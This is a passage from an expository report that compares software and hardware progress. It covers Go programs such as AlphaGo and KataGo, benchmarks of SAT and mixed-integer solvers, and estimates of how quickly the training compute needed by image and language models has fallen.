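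The estimate of half is also rough. Silver and colleagues equate one amateur dan rank with about 230 Elo. At 100 Elo per doubling of computing power, hardware could account for half a rank each year only if programs' computing power slightly more than doubled annually. If it doubled every two years, hardware would account for about a fifth of a rank each year. But developers tended to bring more powerful machines to important tournaments, so the true share is uncertain.

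### Policy and value networks

AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two kinds of neural network. A *policy network* gives a probability for each legal move, which narrows the search to plausible moves. A *value network* estimates who will win from a position, so the program depends less on rollouts.

The developers trained the policy network on 30 million positions from human games. It predicted the human's move 57% of the time, while the best previous result was 44%. They then improved it by having it play against earlier versions of itself. Without search, the improved network won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move.

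To train the value network, the developers generated another 30 million games of self-play and used one position from each. A single evaluation by the value network was nearly as accurate as averaging 100 rollouts played by the improved policy network, and took 15,000 times less computation. Rollouts of 150 moves each would account for this factor, since every move needs its own network evaluation. The developers had to generate the self-play games only once, for training, and the finished program could then assess each position with one evaluation.

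In a tournament that gave each program five seconds per move, AlphaGo on a single machine won 494 of 495 games against other programs. It probably used more computation than its opponents in that time, because its machine had eight graphics processors (GPUs) to evaluate its neural networks, which take several orders of magnitude more computation to evaluate than traditional rules.

Adding hardware helped much less than changing the method. A version of AlphaGo that ran on many machines with 176 GPUs won 77% of its games against the single-machine version, which had 8 GPUs. That is a lead of about 210 Elo, or 47 Elo per doubling of GPUs.

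### Stronger play on fewer chips

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, compared four versions of AlphaGo, called Fan, Lee, Master and Zero, at five seconds per move. Fan and Lee are named after the professional players they defeated, Fan Hui and Lee Sedol. Master beat top professionals 60–0 in online games. Zero learned without any human games. TPUs are Google's own chips for neural networks.

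| Version | Playing hardware | Elo | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan (2015) | 176 GPUs | 3,144 | Human games, then self-play |
| Lee (2016) | 48 TPUs | 3,739 | Human games, then self-play; several months in total |
| Master (2017) | 4 TPUs | 4,858 | Human games, then self-play with Zero's learning method |
| Zero (2017) | 4 TPUs | 5,185 | Self-play only; 29 million games in 40 days |

GPUs and TPUs are different chips, so the drop from 176 GPUs to 48 TPUs does not measure how much the computation fell. Lee and Master are easier to compare because both ran on TPUs. Master used 4 TPUs to Lee's 48 and was rated 1,119 points higher. An early version of Zero, also using 4 TPUs, beat Lee by 100 games to 0 after three days of training.

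The final version's network could also play without search, by choosing the move it gave the highest probability. Playing this way, it was rated 3,055, only 89 points below Fan, which used 176 GPUs.

Much of the improvement came from the design of the networks. Silver and colleagues trained four designs on the same self-play games and gave each the same search and five seconds per move. AlphaGo Lee's networks had 12 layers. Replacing those networks with *residual networks* gained over 600 Elo. This deeper design comes from image recognition and uses blocks of layers that add corrections to their input. Combining the policy and value networks into one gained about another 600 Elo. These gains are at a fixed thinking time, but the deeper networks take more computation to train.

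AlphaGo Zero also learned from its own search. It ran 1,600 simulations for each move of self-play, and the network learned to predict both the move the search chose and the eventual winner. A better network made the next search stronger, which gave the network better moves to learn from. After training, the network could predict much of what a search would find, so the program needed less search during play.

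That training took far more computation than playing a match. Each move took about 0.4 seconds of search, so at 150 moves per game, 29 million games add up to about 55 years of search time. DeepMind fitted this into 40 days by playing games in parallel. AI Impacts' *Interpreting AI compute trends* estimates that computing for AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million, including experiments before the main run. AlphaGo Zero passed AlphaGo Lee's strength after 36 hours of training, while AlphaGo Lee had trained for several months. These times alone don't show which program used more computation.

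### KataGo's cheaper training

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, a program designed to train with less compute. It also starts from random play and learns without human games. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of DeepMind's method, had used 2,000 V100 GPUs for about two weeks, or 74 GPU-years. KataGo surpassed it after 19 days on about 27 V100s, or 1.4 GPU-years, a compute-equivalent gain of about 50. Wu's rougher comparison, based on the number and size of network evaluations in self-play, also gave about 50.

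KataGo did not need more compute than ELF to play at the same level. Their final networks were the same size, and KataGo won 60 to 64% of the games in three matches on a single GPU, one with equal simulations per move and two with equal time.

Wu measured his changes with ablations that lasted about two days each. The last column shows how much longer training takes to reach the same strength without the change.

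| Change | What it does | Elo lost without it | Training time without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playout cap randomization | Mixes deep and quick searches in self-play | 87 | 1.37× |
| Forced playouts and target pruning | Tries unusual moves, but removes the bad ones from the training data | 53 | 1.25× |
| Global pooling | Lets the network use information from the whole board at once | 176 | 1.60× |
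| Auxiliary policy target | Trains the network to predict the opponent's reply too | 74 | 1.30× |
| Ownership and score targets | Train it to predict who will own each point and the final score | 190 | 1.65× |
| Go-specific features | Supply facts about captures and safe areas, and shorten endings | 161 | 1.55× |

KataGo searches deeply on a random quarter of turns and quickly on the rest, and trains only on positions from the deep searches. This method, called playout cap randomization (a playout is one simulation), resolves a conflict between two training needs. Many quick games are best for learning to predict the winner, because each game gives only one result. Learning which move to play requires deeper searches that find better moves than the network would choose by itself.

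The ownership targets make mistakes easier to correct. If KataGo loses because it misjudged one corner, the final result alone doesn't show where the mistake was. Comparing predicted and actual ownership of each point directs the correction to that corner.

Multiplying the six factors gives 9.1, well below 50. Wu suspects that this understates the gain, because several changes became more effective as training continued and the ablations stopped early. Global pooling, target pruning and predicting the opponent's reply had little effect at first, so they look like scale-dependent improvements.

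The ablations also kept some of KataGo's other choices, such as starting with a small network that needed about 1/24 as much compute per evaluation as the final one, and switching to larger networks in stages. Differences in implementation may also explain part of the gap. The 1.4 GPU-years cover only the main run, not the experiments that helped Wu find the recipe.

Later KataGo networks are even stronger, but they also had much more training. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) puts the total for the then-latest networks at over 15,000 V100-equivalent GPU-days, compared with 513 for the original run. So even at equal simulations per move, a newer network's lead would reflect both software progress and about 29 times as much training compute.

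In May 2026 Jang told the Dwarkesh Podcast that building a strong Go program now takes a few thousand dollars of rented compute, whereas DeepMind had spent millions. He attributes much of the drop in cost to AI coding tools. Cheaper hardware also contributed.

### Could it have happened ten years earlier?

Counting only the hardware used to play, Go programs improved suddenly after 2015. DeepMind (2017) rates Crazy Stone, one of the strongest earlier programs, at about 1,900. AlphaGo on a single machine was roughly 1,000 points stronger, a gain that would take more than four years at 230 points a year. The best rating then rose by another 2,041 points in the two years from AlphaGo Fan to AlphaGo Zero.

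The change was less abrupt in other ways. Before AlphaGo, neural networks without search already won 11% of games against Pachi. The large gains also came with very large training runs, so they aren't evidence of a similar jump at fixed training compute.

Much older computers could probably have run the trained networks. AlphaGo Zero's machine made 1,600 evaluations in 0.4 seconds, or about one every 0.25 milliseconds. The version without search needed only one evaluation per move, so a computer 10,000 times slower could have run it in a few seconds per move if the network fit in memory. That version was nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan, which had beaten the European champion 5–0.

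Training would have been harder ten years earlier, but perhaps not impossible. If the computation available per dollar doubles every two years, a dollar bought 1/32 as much then. Training KataGo, which took 27 GPUs 19 days, would have cost as much as running about 860 of those GPUs for the same time. That is a large project, but smaller than ELF's. AlphaGo Zero's cost would have risen from $10 million to $320 million. The real costs would probably have been higher, because chips improved especially quickly at running neural networks.

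MCTS needs no such training. On a computer 32 times slower than those of 2006, an MCTS program would lose at least 500 Elo, or about two ranks, at Grace's 100 points per doubling of computing power. It could have run in 1996, but it is unclear whether it would have beaten that year's hand-written programs.

The least likely part is that researchers would have discovered the neural-network methods on old hardware. They had tried some of the main ideas much earlier. NeuroGo, a program from 1996, trained a neural network through self-play, but according to Silver and colleagues it played at a weak amateur level. In 2008, Ilya Sutskever and Vinod Nair trained networks to imitate expert Go players. AlphaGo Zero's residual design came years later, from research on image recognition. Even with that design, a researcher limited to short training runs might have rejected some of KataGo's best changes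 because they showed little benefit at first.

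## Mathematical solvers rerun on old and new machines

Part of the improvement in chess and Go programs came from training on other machines, which a test on a single machine doesn't count. Mathematical solvers generally need no training run, so such a test misses less of the computation behind their results. The best records of progress are for satisfiability and mixed-integer programming solvers.

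A satisfiability (SAT) problem is a list of conditions on variables that can each be true or false. A SAT solver looks for values that meet all the conditions, or proves that there are none. A mixed-integer programming problem asks for the highest or lowest value of some quantity, such as the cost of running a delivery network, within limits given by linear equations and inequalities. Some of the variables, such as the number of warehouses to build, must be whole numbers, which makes the problem much harder.

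Both fields suit a test on fixed hardware because researchers share large collections of problems in standard file formats, and enough old programs survive to rerun on those problems.

### The SAT time leap

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran old and new solvers on old and new machines. The old machine had a 467 MHz Pentium III processor from 1999, and the new one, from 2019, had Xeon processors running at up to 3 GHz. Each solver had 900 seconds for each of 200 problems.

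| Solver | Year | Solved on the 1999 machine | Solved on the 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 1996 | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff | 2001 | 48 | 71 |
| siege | 2003 | 37 | 93 |
| *Average of the old solvers* | | *53* | *80* |
| Glucose | 2016 | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL | 2019 | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 | 2019 | 77 | 195 |
| *Average of the new solvers* | | *94* | *191* |

On average, the new solvers solved 41 more problems than the old solvers on the old machine and 111 more on the new one. The old solvers solved 27 more problems on the new machine than on the old one, and the new solvers solved 97 more. Changing both the solvers and the machine raised the number solved by 138, about twice the sum of the separate gains (41 + 27 = 68).

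One likely reason is that developers write solvers for the machines they have. MapleSat19 won the 2019 SAT Race, but on the 1999 machine it solved only four more problems than Grasp, a program 23 years older. Fichte and colleagues have no firm explanation, but they suspect MapleSat19's data structures and heavy tuning for modern hardware, among other things. The old solvers also differ in how well they use a faster machine. Twenty years of hardware progress let siege solve 56 more problems, but Grasp only 3 more.

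The choice of problems may also make hardware and software appear to reinforce each other in the counts of solved problems, even if their underlying speed-ups just multiplied. The 200 problems come from a public set whose creators measured the difficulty of competition problems from 2009 and 2012 and sampled them along a bell curve, so many are of similar, middling difficulty. Better software alone might solve only a few of these, while better software on a faster machine might solve many more.

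Fichte and colleagues also counted the problems that at least one solver in each group could solve. The old solvers solved 87 on the old machine and 124 on the new one. The new solvers solved 124 on the old machine and 198 on the new one. By this measure, twenty years of software progress and twenty years of hardware progress each added 37 problems to the original 87. By the averages, software was slightly ahead, 94 to 80.

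The old machine had 1.5 GB of memory and the new one had 128 GB. To keep this from deciding the result, the researchers limited every run to 512 MB, about as much as an ordinary Intel machine had in 2002. They also tried 1 GB for some solvers and saw very little difference. They tested only solvers that run on a single processor core, since the old machine couldn't run many cores at once. Both decisions make hardware progress look smaller than it was because they take away advantages of the new machine.

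The comparison had to leave out problems at both ends of the difficulty range. Glucose solved almost every problem in a collection from the early 1990s in under a second, so those problems were too easy to distinguish the solvers. Many recent competition problems were too large to run on the old machine, so better software would have been little help on them without better hardware.

The choice of old solvers probably matters most. In the early 1990s, the main method was to guess the value of a variable, work out the consequences and back up after a contradiction. Some solvers from the later 1990s also work out which guesses caused the contradiction and add a condition that rules out that combination of guesses everywhere. All three old solvers in the table do this. Satz, a 1998 solver that doesn't, solved 7 problems on the old machine and 9 on the new one. With Satz as the baseline, nearly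 all of the improvement would have come from software rather than hardware.

The result is different for versions of the two methods that the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote in a uniform style, without hardware-specific tricks. With the same program simplifying the problems beforehand, the older method solved 4 problems on the old machine and 45 on the new one, while the newer method solved 31 and 104. So changing only the machine added 41 problems, compared with 27 from changing only the method.

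Unlike these counts, SAT competitions give a yearly speed-up, because some problems appear in more than one contest. Grace compared the fastest times in the 2007 and 2009 competitions, which used the same processors. For problems from industry and those made by hand, the time needed fell by an average of 13% a year, a speed-up of about 1.15× a year. It fell by 36% a year from 2009 to 2011. The organizers changed machines in between, but Grace doubts that this explains the difference. Over both periods, times improved by 24% a year for problems that had taken more than 100 seconds and by 9% a year for those that had taken less than one second.

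### Mixed-integer programming, version by version

A mixed-integer solver starts by ignoring the whole-number requirement, which leaves a *linear program* that is much easier to solve. If the answer includes 2.4 warehouses, the solver splits the problem into one version with at most 2 and another with at least 3, and solves each. Repeating this builds a tree. The solver can abandon a branch when even its fractional answer is worse than a whole-number answer it has already found. *Cutting planes* are extra constraints that exclude fractional answers without excluding any whole-number ones, so the solver needs fewer branches.

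Because companies pay for these solvers, developers have released new versions regularly for decades. Bixby's *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (2012) describes a test of twelve versions of the commercial solver CPLEX on identical machines. Bixby used 1,892 problems from industry and universities, with a limit of 30,000 seconds (just over eight hours) for each. He compared each version with the next on the problems that at least one of the two could solve, and took the geometric mean of the speed-ups. Multiplying the eleven means gives a total speed-up of more than 29,000 times between 1991 and 2007.

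The largest step, a factor of more than 10, came in 1998. Mathematicians had been developing cutting planes and other techniques for about thirty years, and in the 1980s researchers had modified commercial solvers to show that the techniques worked on real problems. But the solvers on sale still used basically the algorithms of the 1970s. For version 6.5, CPLEX's developers tried to include as many of the neglected ideas as possible. The jump therefore measures how quickly a company adopted existing ideas rather than how quickly researchers produced them. The second-largest step, about 5.5 times, came from a mature version of one algorithm for linear programs.

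Earlier hardware had restricted the algorithms. Some of the first commercial work used a version of the IBM 7094, a 1960s computer, that had only tape storage, so the solver had to follow each branch to the bottom before backing up. According to Bixby, the next generation of machines let programmers try methods that would have been unworkable before.

By 2009 Gurobi, a competing solver, was about as fast as the last CPLEX version in the test, and it became 16.2 times faster over the next three years. From these figures, Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, calculate that speed on fixed hardware doubled every 13 months for 21 years. They estimate that hardware improved by a factor of about 1,500 over the same period. They caution that Bixby headed Gurobi and had an incentive to show progress, and that they know of no related field where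 measured progress in algorithms was faster.

*The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites an estimate that solvers became 780,000 times faster from 1991 to 2015. Bixby's two factors multiply to a speedup of about 470,000 times by 2012. If the two estimates used the same method, solvers improved by only about 1.2× a year from 2012 to 2015.

### Why the same two versions differ by 68 times or 29,000

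*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) summarizes an earlier test in which Lodi directly compared the first and last of these CPLEX versions. The geometric mean speed-up on 1,734 problems was 67.9, several hundred times smaller than Bixby's figure.

The time limit explains part of the difference. In a related test on 1,852 problems with a limit of 30,000 seconds, the 1991 version solved 15% and the 2007 version solved 67%. Researchers usually count a failed run as if it had finished at the limit. If the old version would have needed a century and the new one needs 1,000 seconds, the recorded speed-up is only 30-fold.

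Multiplying the steps can also make the total too large. Suppose version 2 cuts the time for problem A from 10,000 seconds to 100, while problem B remains unsolved. Problem B is left out of this comparison, so the first step is 100×. Version 3 leaves A's time unchanged but solves B in 300 seconds. With B's earlier time counted as 30,000 seconds, its speed-up is 100×, and the geometric mean for A and B is 10×. The two steps multiply to 1,000×, but comparing version 1 directly with version 3 gives 100× for both problems.

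The direct figure is therefore probably too low, but the 29,000-fold figure doesn't mean that typical problems became 29,000 times faster to solve. Hernandez and Brown regard their trend as conservative because of the time limit. The limit would make a direct comparison conservative, but not necessarily a chain of steps. The yearly rate depends heavily on which of the two figures is used.

| Mixed-integer comparison | Period | Speed-up on fixed hardware | Average yearly factor |
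|---|---|---|---|
| CPLEX 1.2 to 11, steps multiplied (Bixby) | 1991–2007 | 29,000× | 1.9× |
| CPLEX 1.2 to 11, direct (Lodi) | 1991–2007 | 68× | 1.3× |
| CPLEX 5 to 8, direct | 1997–2002 | 12× | 1.6× |
| CPLEX 8 to 12.5, direct | 2002–2012 | 4.7× | 1.2× |
| Best old to best new solver, direct (Koch and colleagues) | about 2001–2020 | 50× | 1.2× |

The third comparison includes the 1998 jump. All the averages depend on how hard the problems are. CPLEX 8 was on average 528 times faster than CPLEX 5 on problems that had taken CPLEX 5 more than 27 hours, compared with 12 times faster on the full set.

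### From unsolvable to solved

Koch and colleagues ran a group of solvers from about 2000 to 2003 and a group released by 2020 on the same modern desktop computer, then compared the best result from each group. On the 105 mixed-integer problems that both groups could solve within a day, the newer solvers were about 50 times faster.

To estimate the effect of hardware, the researchers ran an old version of CPLEX on an 870 MHz Pentium III and on the modern machine. The modern machine was about 20 times faster, though this factor halved in one test when they kept all its cores busy. Software and hardware improvements together gave a speed-up of about 1,000 times. The new solvers don't run on the old computer, so the researchers could not measure their performance there.

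The new solvers could use up to eight cores, while the old ones ran almost entirely on one, so part of the 50-fold gain comes from using more cores. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that they may have exaggerated the progress by testing on public problem collections that developers had used to tune the newer solvers.

However, the 50-fold figure leaves out the problems that improved most. One modern benchmark has 240 problems, 149 of which no old solver could solve, even with a full day on the modern machine. The new solvers took a geometric mean of 104 seconds on these. Koch and colleagues decline to turn this into a speed-up, because the result would depend almost entirely on the time limit. Counting unsolved problems as solved at the limit gives a software speed-up of 37 times with a one-hour limit and 335 times with a 24-hour limit.

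More computing power would not have helped the old solvers much. Raising the time limit from 2 to 24 hours let them solve only 14 more problems. Similarly, Christiano found that almost no amount of hardware would bring old chess algorithms to the 2015 level of play.

Search trees can grow so large that a program searching the same tree 20 times faster may still be far from finishing. Better algorithms can shrink the tree. For one problem, the best old solver searched 28,354 nodes and took 32 hours on the Pentium III, while the best new solver needed one node and less than 3 seconds on the modern machine. That is about 44,000 times faster, and hardware accounts for a factor of roughly 20.

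For linear programs, which need no such tree, the same study found a software gain of only 9 times. Given enough time and memory, the old solvers could solve nearly all the same problems. Koch and colleagues found little theoretical progress on linear programming in those twenty years. Bixby had measured a software gain of 3,300 times between 1988 and 2004, about twice the hardware gain. By 2012, however, he saw essentially no improvement in the standard algorithms since 2004.

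Even a long pause doesn't prove that a field has run out of improvements. In the mid-1980s, after nearly forty years of work on linear programming, researchers generally believed that its main algorithm was close to its final form. Most of the 3,300-fold gain came after that. Hardware may also contribute to the next advance. In 2020 none of the leading solvers used graphics processors, but *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) reports that researchers are now using them effectively for linear programs.

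### A slow case: compilers

Compilers translate programmers' code into processor instructions, and an optimizing compiler looks for faster instructions that give the same result. In 1998 the computer scientist Todd Proebsting proposed that improvements in compiler optimization double the speed of programs only every 18 years, or about 4% a year, which became known as Proebsting's law.

His calculation was deliberately rough. He assumed that turning on all of a compiler's optimizations makes a typical program about four times faster, and that researchers had taken about 36 years to achieve this. A fourfold speedup is two doublings, so program speed doubled about once every 18 years.

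The hardware test by Koch and colleagues offers limited evidence that better compilers explain little of the 50-fold gain in mixed-integer programming. One routine in CPLEX seems to have stayed the same between version 7, from 2000, and version 12.10, from 2019, since both versions took exactly the same number of steps on 16 problems. At Proebsting's rate, about twenty years of better compilers should have made the newer version twice as fast, but the researchers measured no difference on the same machine. The test covers only this routine, whose speed depends heavily on memory, which a compiler can't make faster.

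### Were the famous examples chosen because they improved?

Grace's 2013 survey covered six domains: SAT, chess and Go (counted as one), factoring large numbers, physics simulation, operations research (which includes mixed-integer programming) and machine learning. Overall, she found that gains from software were roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware. Grace says that estimates of this kind are optimistic in many cases, though this range is often cited as a general rule.

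People tend to write about the algorithms that have improved fastest. The physics simulations in Grace's survey came from reports where they had been chosen to show gains from software, and mixed-integer programming attracted attention partly because of its speed-ups. Grace therefore gives more weight to competitions, where the organizers choose problems before anyone knows how much progress there will be.

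Measured progress in SAT solvers depends partly on how the test problems are chosen. João Marques-Silva collected problems to illustrate how much solvers had improved. One of them took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.01 seconds in 2001, an average improvement of 5.6× a year. It is unclear what hardware he used, so some of that speedup may come from faster machines. On the competition problems, solvers improved by only 1.15× a year from 2007 to 2009. Solvers probably improved faster in the 1990s, but part of the gap surely comes from picking the problems afterward. Even Marques-Silva's collection includes one problem that none of the listed solvers finished within the time limit.

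The way people assemble benchmarks can also shift the result in either direction. Koch and colleagues point out that a problem rarely enters a collection if a solver handles it easily the first time, so collections contain many hard problems, on which solvers have more room to improve. But people also avoid formulating problems in ways that current solvers can't handle, so collections leave out some problems that only future solvers could make practical.

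Sherry and Thompson reduced the selection problem in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021) by surveying many algorithms instead of a few famous ones. They grouped the algorithms into families by the problem they solve, such as sorting a list. About half of the families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved enough to change where people could use them. For problems of moderate size, 30 to 43% of families had improved at least about as much as hardware.

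They calculated these gains from formulas for the number of steps an algorithm needs, not by timing old and new programs. One example is the maximum subarray problem, which is to find the run of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. The simplest method adds up the numbers between every possible start and end, which takes about n³ steps for a list of n numbers. A better method goes through the list once, in about n steps. The compute-equivalent gain is therefore about n², or a million for a list of 1,000 numbers and a trillion for a list of a million.

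The Computing Community Consortium (2024) compares the trillionfold gain with a hardware gain of about 30,000 times over 30 years. The old method's running time grows with the cube of the list's length, so hardware 30,000 times faster could handle a list only about 31 times as long in the same time. Better algorithms therefore matter more as problems grow. But the comparison assumes that someone would otherwise have run the old method on a million numbers, which would take more than 30 years at a billion steps per second.

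Step formulas can also miss practical progress. On the same 1999 computer, Glucose solved more than twice as many of the 200 problems as zChaff. Yet SAT solvers might seem to have barely improved if judged by worst-case steps, which still grow exponentially with problem size for every known method. Some algorithm families may have failed to improve because their first algorithm was already close to the best possible.

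Even so, the survey is good evidence against treating the famous cases as typical. Algorithm Wiki's *Improvement Rankings*, based on 113 families, shows differences of many orders of magnitude among just four of them, and warns that a few case studies are unlikely to represent the whole field.

The fast cases may still show how quickly software can improve on a problem that attracts unusual effort. Companies had strong commercial reasons to improve mixed-integer solvers, and Grace expects advanced AI to attract much more investment than most of the fields she studied. She suggests using an optimistic sample to estimate the high end of progress. But effort does not guarantee fast progress. Researchers produced many of the ideas that made mixed-integer solvers faster in the decades before 1998, but commercial programs hardly used them during that time.

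## Estimates of the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance

Most estimates of software progress in machine learning come from models that developers have already trained. Researchers could rerun twenty-year-old solvers on a desktop computer, but retraining large neural networks would be very expensive and would often have to be done without the original code or data. Researchers instead collect each model's training compute, release date and performance, and work out how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen.

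There are two ways to estimate how the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance changes over time. One is to pick a level and track the least training compute that has reached it. The other is to fit a formula that predicts performance from compute and date, then calculate how much compute a year of better methods can replace. For language models, both approaches usually show the compute needed falling several-fold each year. These estimates are very uncertain, and they mostly describe catch-up progress in years when developers' compute was growing quickly.

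### Matching AlexNet

Hernandez and Brown measured the compute needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. They trained later designs, mostly from open-source code, until the five best guesses of each included the right ImageNet label for 79.1% of photographs, which was their measure of AlexNet's performance, and counted the FLOP used. The compute needed fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. It halved every 16 months, which is an efficiency gain of about 1.7× a year. Hardware improving at the original rate of Moore's law would have improved by a factor of 11 over the same period.

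A new design can save compute by needing fewer passes through the training photographs or by doing less arithmetic in each pass. The table shows how much each record-setting design saved compared with AlexNet.

| Design | Fewer passes | Less compute per pass | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet (2014) | 11× | 0.38× | 4.3× |
| MobileNet v1 (2017) | 8.2× | 1.35× | 11× |
| ShuffleNet v1 (2017) | 3.8× | 5.5× | 21× |
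| ShuffleNet v2 (2018) | 4.5× | 5.5× | 25× |
| EfficientNet-b0 (2019) | 22× | 2.0× | 44× |

GoogLeNet used 2.6 times as much compute per pass as AlexNet, but it learned so much faster that it still came out ahead.

The factor of 44 depends on some fairly arbitrary details. AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes and gained 0.3 percentage points in the remaining 28. If its training had stopped after 62 passes, the factor would have been 30. Hernandez and Brown also made the newer networks' learning rate (the size of each adjustment) fall more smoothly during training. This often made the factor 2 to 4 times as large, without meaningfully affecting the networks' final accuracy.

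Even so, Hernandez and Brown think their method underestimates software progress, because it measures only the gains made after someone first reaches the target performance. It leaves out whatever made AlexNet possible. They suggest that scaling up an earlier game-playing network to AlphaGo's level of Go could easily have taken 1,000 times more compute than AlphaGo used. The factor of 44 excludes gains of this kind, which matter a lot for frontier progress at fixed compute.

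The rate also varies by task. In machine translation, the Transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models, matched a 2014 system with 61 times less training compute. The compute needed therefore halved about every 6 months.

Hernandez and Brown also tried a harder ImageNet target, the accuracy of a 2015 network called ResNet-50, and got almost the same halving time, 17 months. This is reassuring, but they had few data points. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, used a stricter measure, the share of photographs for which the classifier's single best guess is right, and found much more variation.

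| Target accuracy | Halving time |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months |
| 70% | 7.5 months |
| 80% | 6.7 months |
| 84% | 5.4 months |
| 88% | 0.7 months |

Taken literally, the last row means that software improved about 250,000-fold a year, an extreme case of the distortion that hard targets cause. But the target doesn't fully explain the gap between the two studies. A target of 60%, close to AlexNet's score of about 63% on the stricter measure, still gives a halving time about half as long as Hernandez and Brown's.

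### Fitting a formula to many models

Erdil and Besiroglu's main estimate avoids choosing a target. They gathered published results for more than a hundred ImageNet classifiers and fitted a formula in which accuracy depends on training compute, the number of training images and the year. They used the original results because a modern copy of an old network can benefit from later improvements. (Hernandez and Brown acknowledge this problem with their copy of AlexNet, which probably started from better initial settings than the original.)

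The fitted formula implies that the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves every 9 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. The central estimate is equivalent to a reduction of about 2.5× a year. Better algorithms accounted for 25 to 70% of the accuracy gained between pairs of well-known classifiers, with the higher shares mostly in the early years.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) applied this approach to 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. It measured performance by the models' *loss* on Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank, an older standard collection of text. The better a model predicts the next piece of text, the lower its loss.

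Their starting point is a *scaling law*, a formula for how loss falls as a model and its training data grow:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and D is the amount of training text. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and dataset became. A, B, α and β are constants. To represent software progress, Ho and colleagues let the two reducible parts of the loss shrink over time:

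L = E + (A/N^α) × e^(−a(Y−Y₀)) + (B/D^β) × e^(−b(Y−Y₀))

Y is the publication date in years, and Y₀ is a reference date. The constants a and b describe how quickly better methods reduce each part of the loss.

To get a halving time, consider the last term. After one year, better methods have multiplied it by e^(−b). A developer who only wants to match last year's loss can let D shrink until D^β has fallen by the same factor, which means dividing D by e^(b/β). By the same reasoning, N can shrink by a factor of e^(a/α). Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so the two savings multiply. The compute requirement therefore falls by a factor of e^g each year, where

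g = a/α + b/β,

and the halving time is ln 2 / g.

The fitted values are a = 0.004, α = 0.068, b = 0.036 and β = 0.040. They give g = 0.06 + 0.90 = 0.96, and a halving time of 0.693/0.96 = 0.72 years, or 8.7 months. Ho and colleagues refit the formula to many random resamples of the data and report the median halving time, 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. A halving time of 8.4 months is equivalent to a factor of about 2.7× per year, with a range from 1.8× to 6.3×. People usually round it to 3×.

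In this calculation, nearly all the progress comes from using data better. The evidence for that split is weak, because neither a nor b is statistically distinguishable from zero. Resamples that gave a high value for one tended to give a low value for the other, so the combined rate was much more stable than the split between parameters and data.

The estimate also stays fairly similar when the formula changes. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions, and the ten that best predicted the performance of models left out of the fit gave a median halving time of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. They also tried a simpler method, tracking the least compute that reached a target performance. The halving time was 5.9 months for matching GPT-2, 6.9 months for Gopher and 14.9 months for Megatron-LM.

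Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000×. Ho and colleagues point out that their data show no gain even half that large. Some improvements also save more compute at larger scales, which the formula does not account for, so the total is not a reliable guide to how well a very small modern model could perform.

### If the best-funded laboratories also have the best software

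The formula includes a model's date but not its developer, so it assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given time. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows how this assumption can distort the result.

Suppose the best-funded laboratories have both the most training data and the best methods. Their models do better for both reasons, but the whole difference is attributed to data in the fit. This overstates the effect of data, so a year of better methods seems to replace less data than it does, and the estimated rate of software progress is too low.

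The bias can also make the estimated rate of progress too high. A laboratory with much better methods might train the leading model on a modest amount of data, while its rivals compensate for weaker methods by using more. Data would then look less useful than it is.

Whitfill simulated both cases using the dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' data, with the true rate of progress set at 45% a year. When better methods went with larger datasets (a correlation of 0.5), the standard fit gave an estimate of only 16.5% a year. With a correlation of −0.5, it gave 93%. The exact figures depend on how much he assumed software quality varies between laboratories, but they show that a moderate correlation could change the estimate a lot.

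Some evidence suggests that the estimate is too high. Experiments that train models of different sizes with the same methods give a β of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. The rate for data is b/β, so a β that is nine times too small makes the rate nine times too high. Correcting this would divide the exponential rate g by nine, not the yearly factor. An estimate of 3× a year would become 3^(1/9), or about 1.13×, and the halving time would rise from under 8 months to almost 6 years.

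Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had already noticed the discrepancy and offered one such reason. About 80% of their models with known compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP. Scaling laws with quite different exponents look similar over much of that range, so it is hard to tell from the data which exponent is right.

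### Compute was growing at the same time

Ho and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has doubled about every 6 months since the start of deep learning, or 4× a year. They put the increase from 2014 to 2023 at about a millionfold, or 4.6× a year. Compute for the largest training runs grew faster earlier on. Hernandez and Brown cite a 300,000× increase between 2012 and 2018, or an average of about 8× a year.

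Training compute grew faster than the roughly 3× a year gained from software improvements. In Ho and colleagues' data, larger models and datasets explain about 93% of the improvement between a 2018 Transformer and GPT-3, and better methods explain only about 7%. Across all the pairs of models they compared, scaling explains 60 to 95% of the improvement.

This growth makes it hard to separate the effects of software progress and compute. If every newer model also used more compute, fast software progress with a small benefit from compute could explain the data as well as slow software progress with a large benefit from compute. Estimates therefore depend on exceptions, such as small recent models that match large older ones.

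The data also contain no period in which compute stayed constant, so they can't show what the rate would be under a compute cap.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

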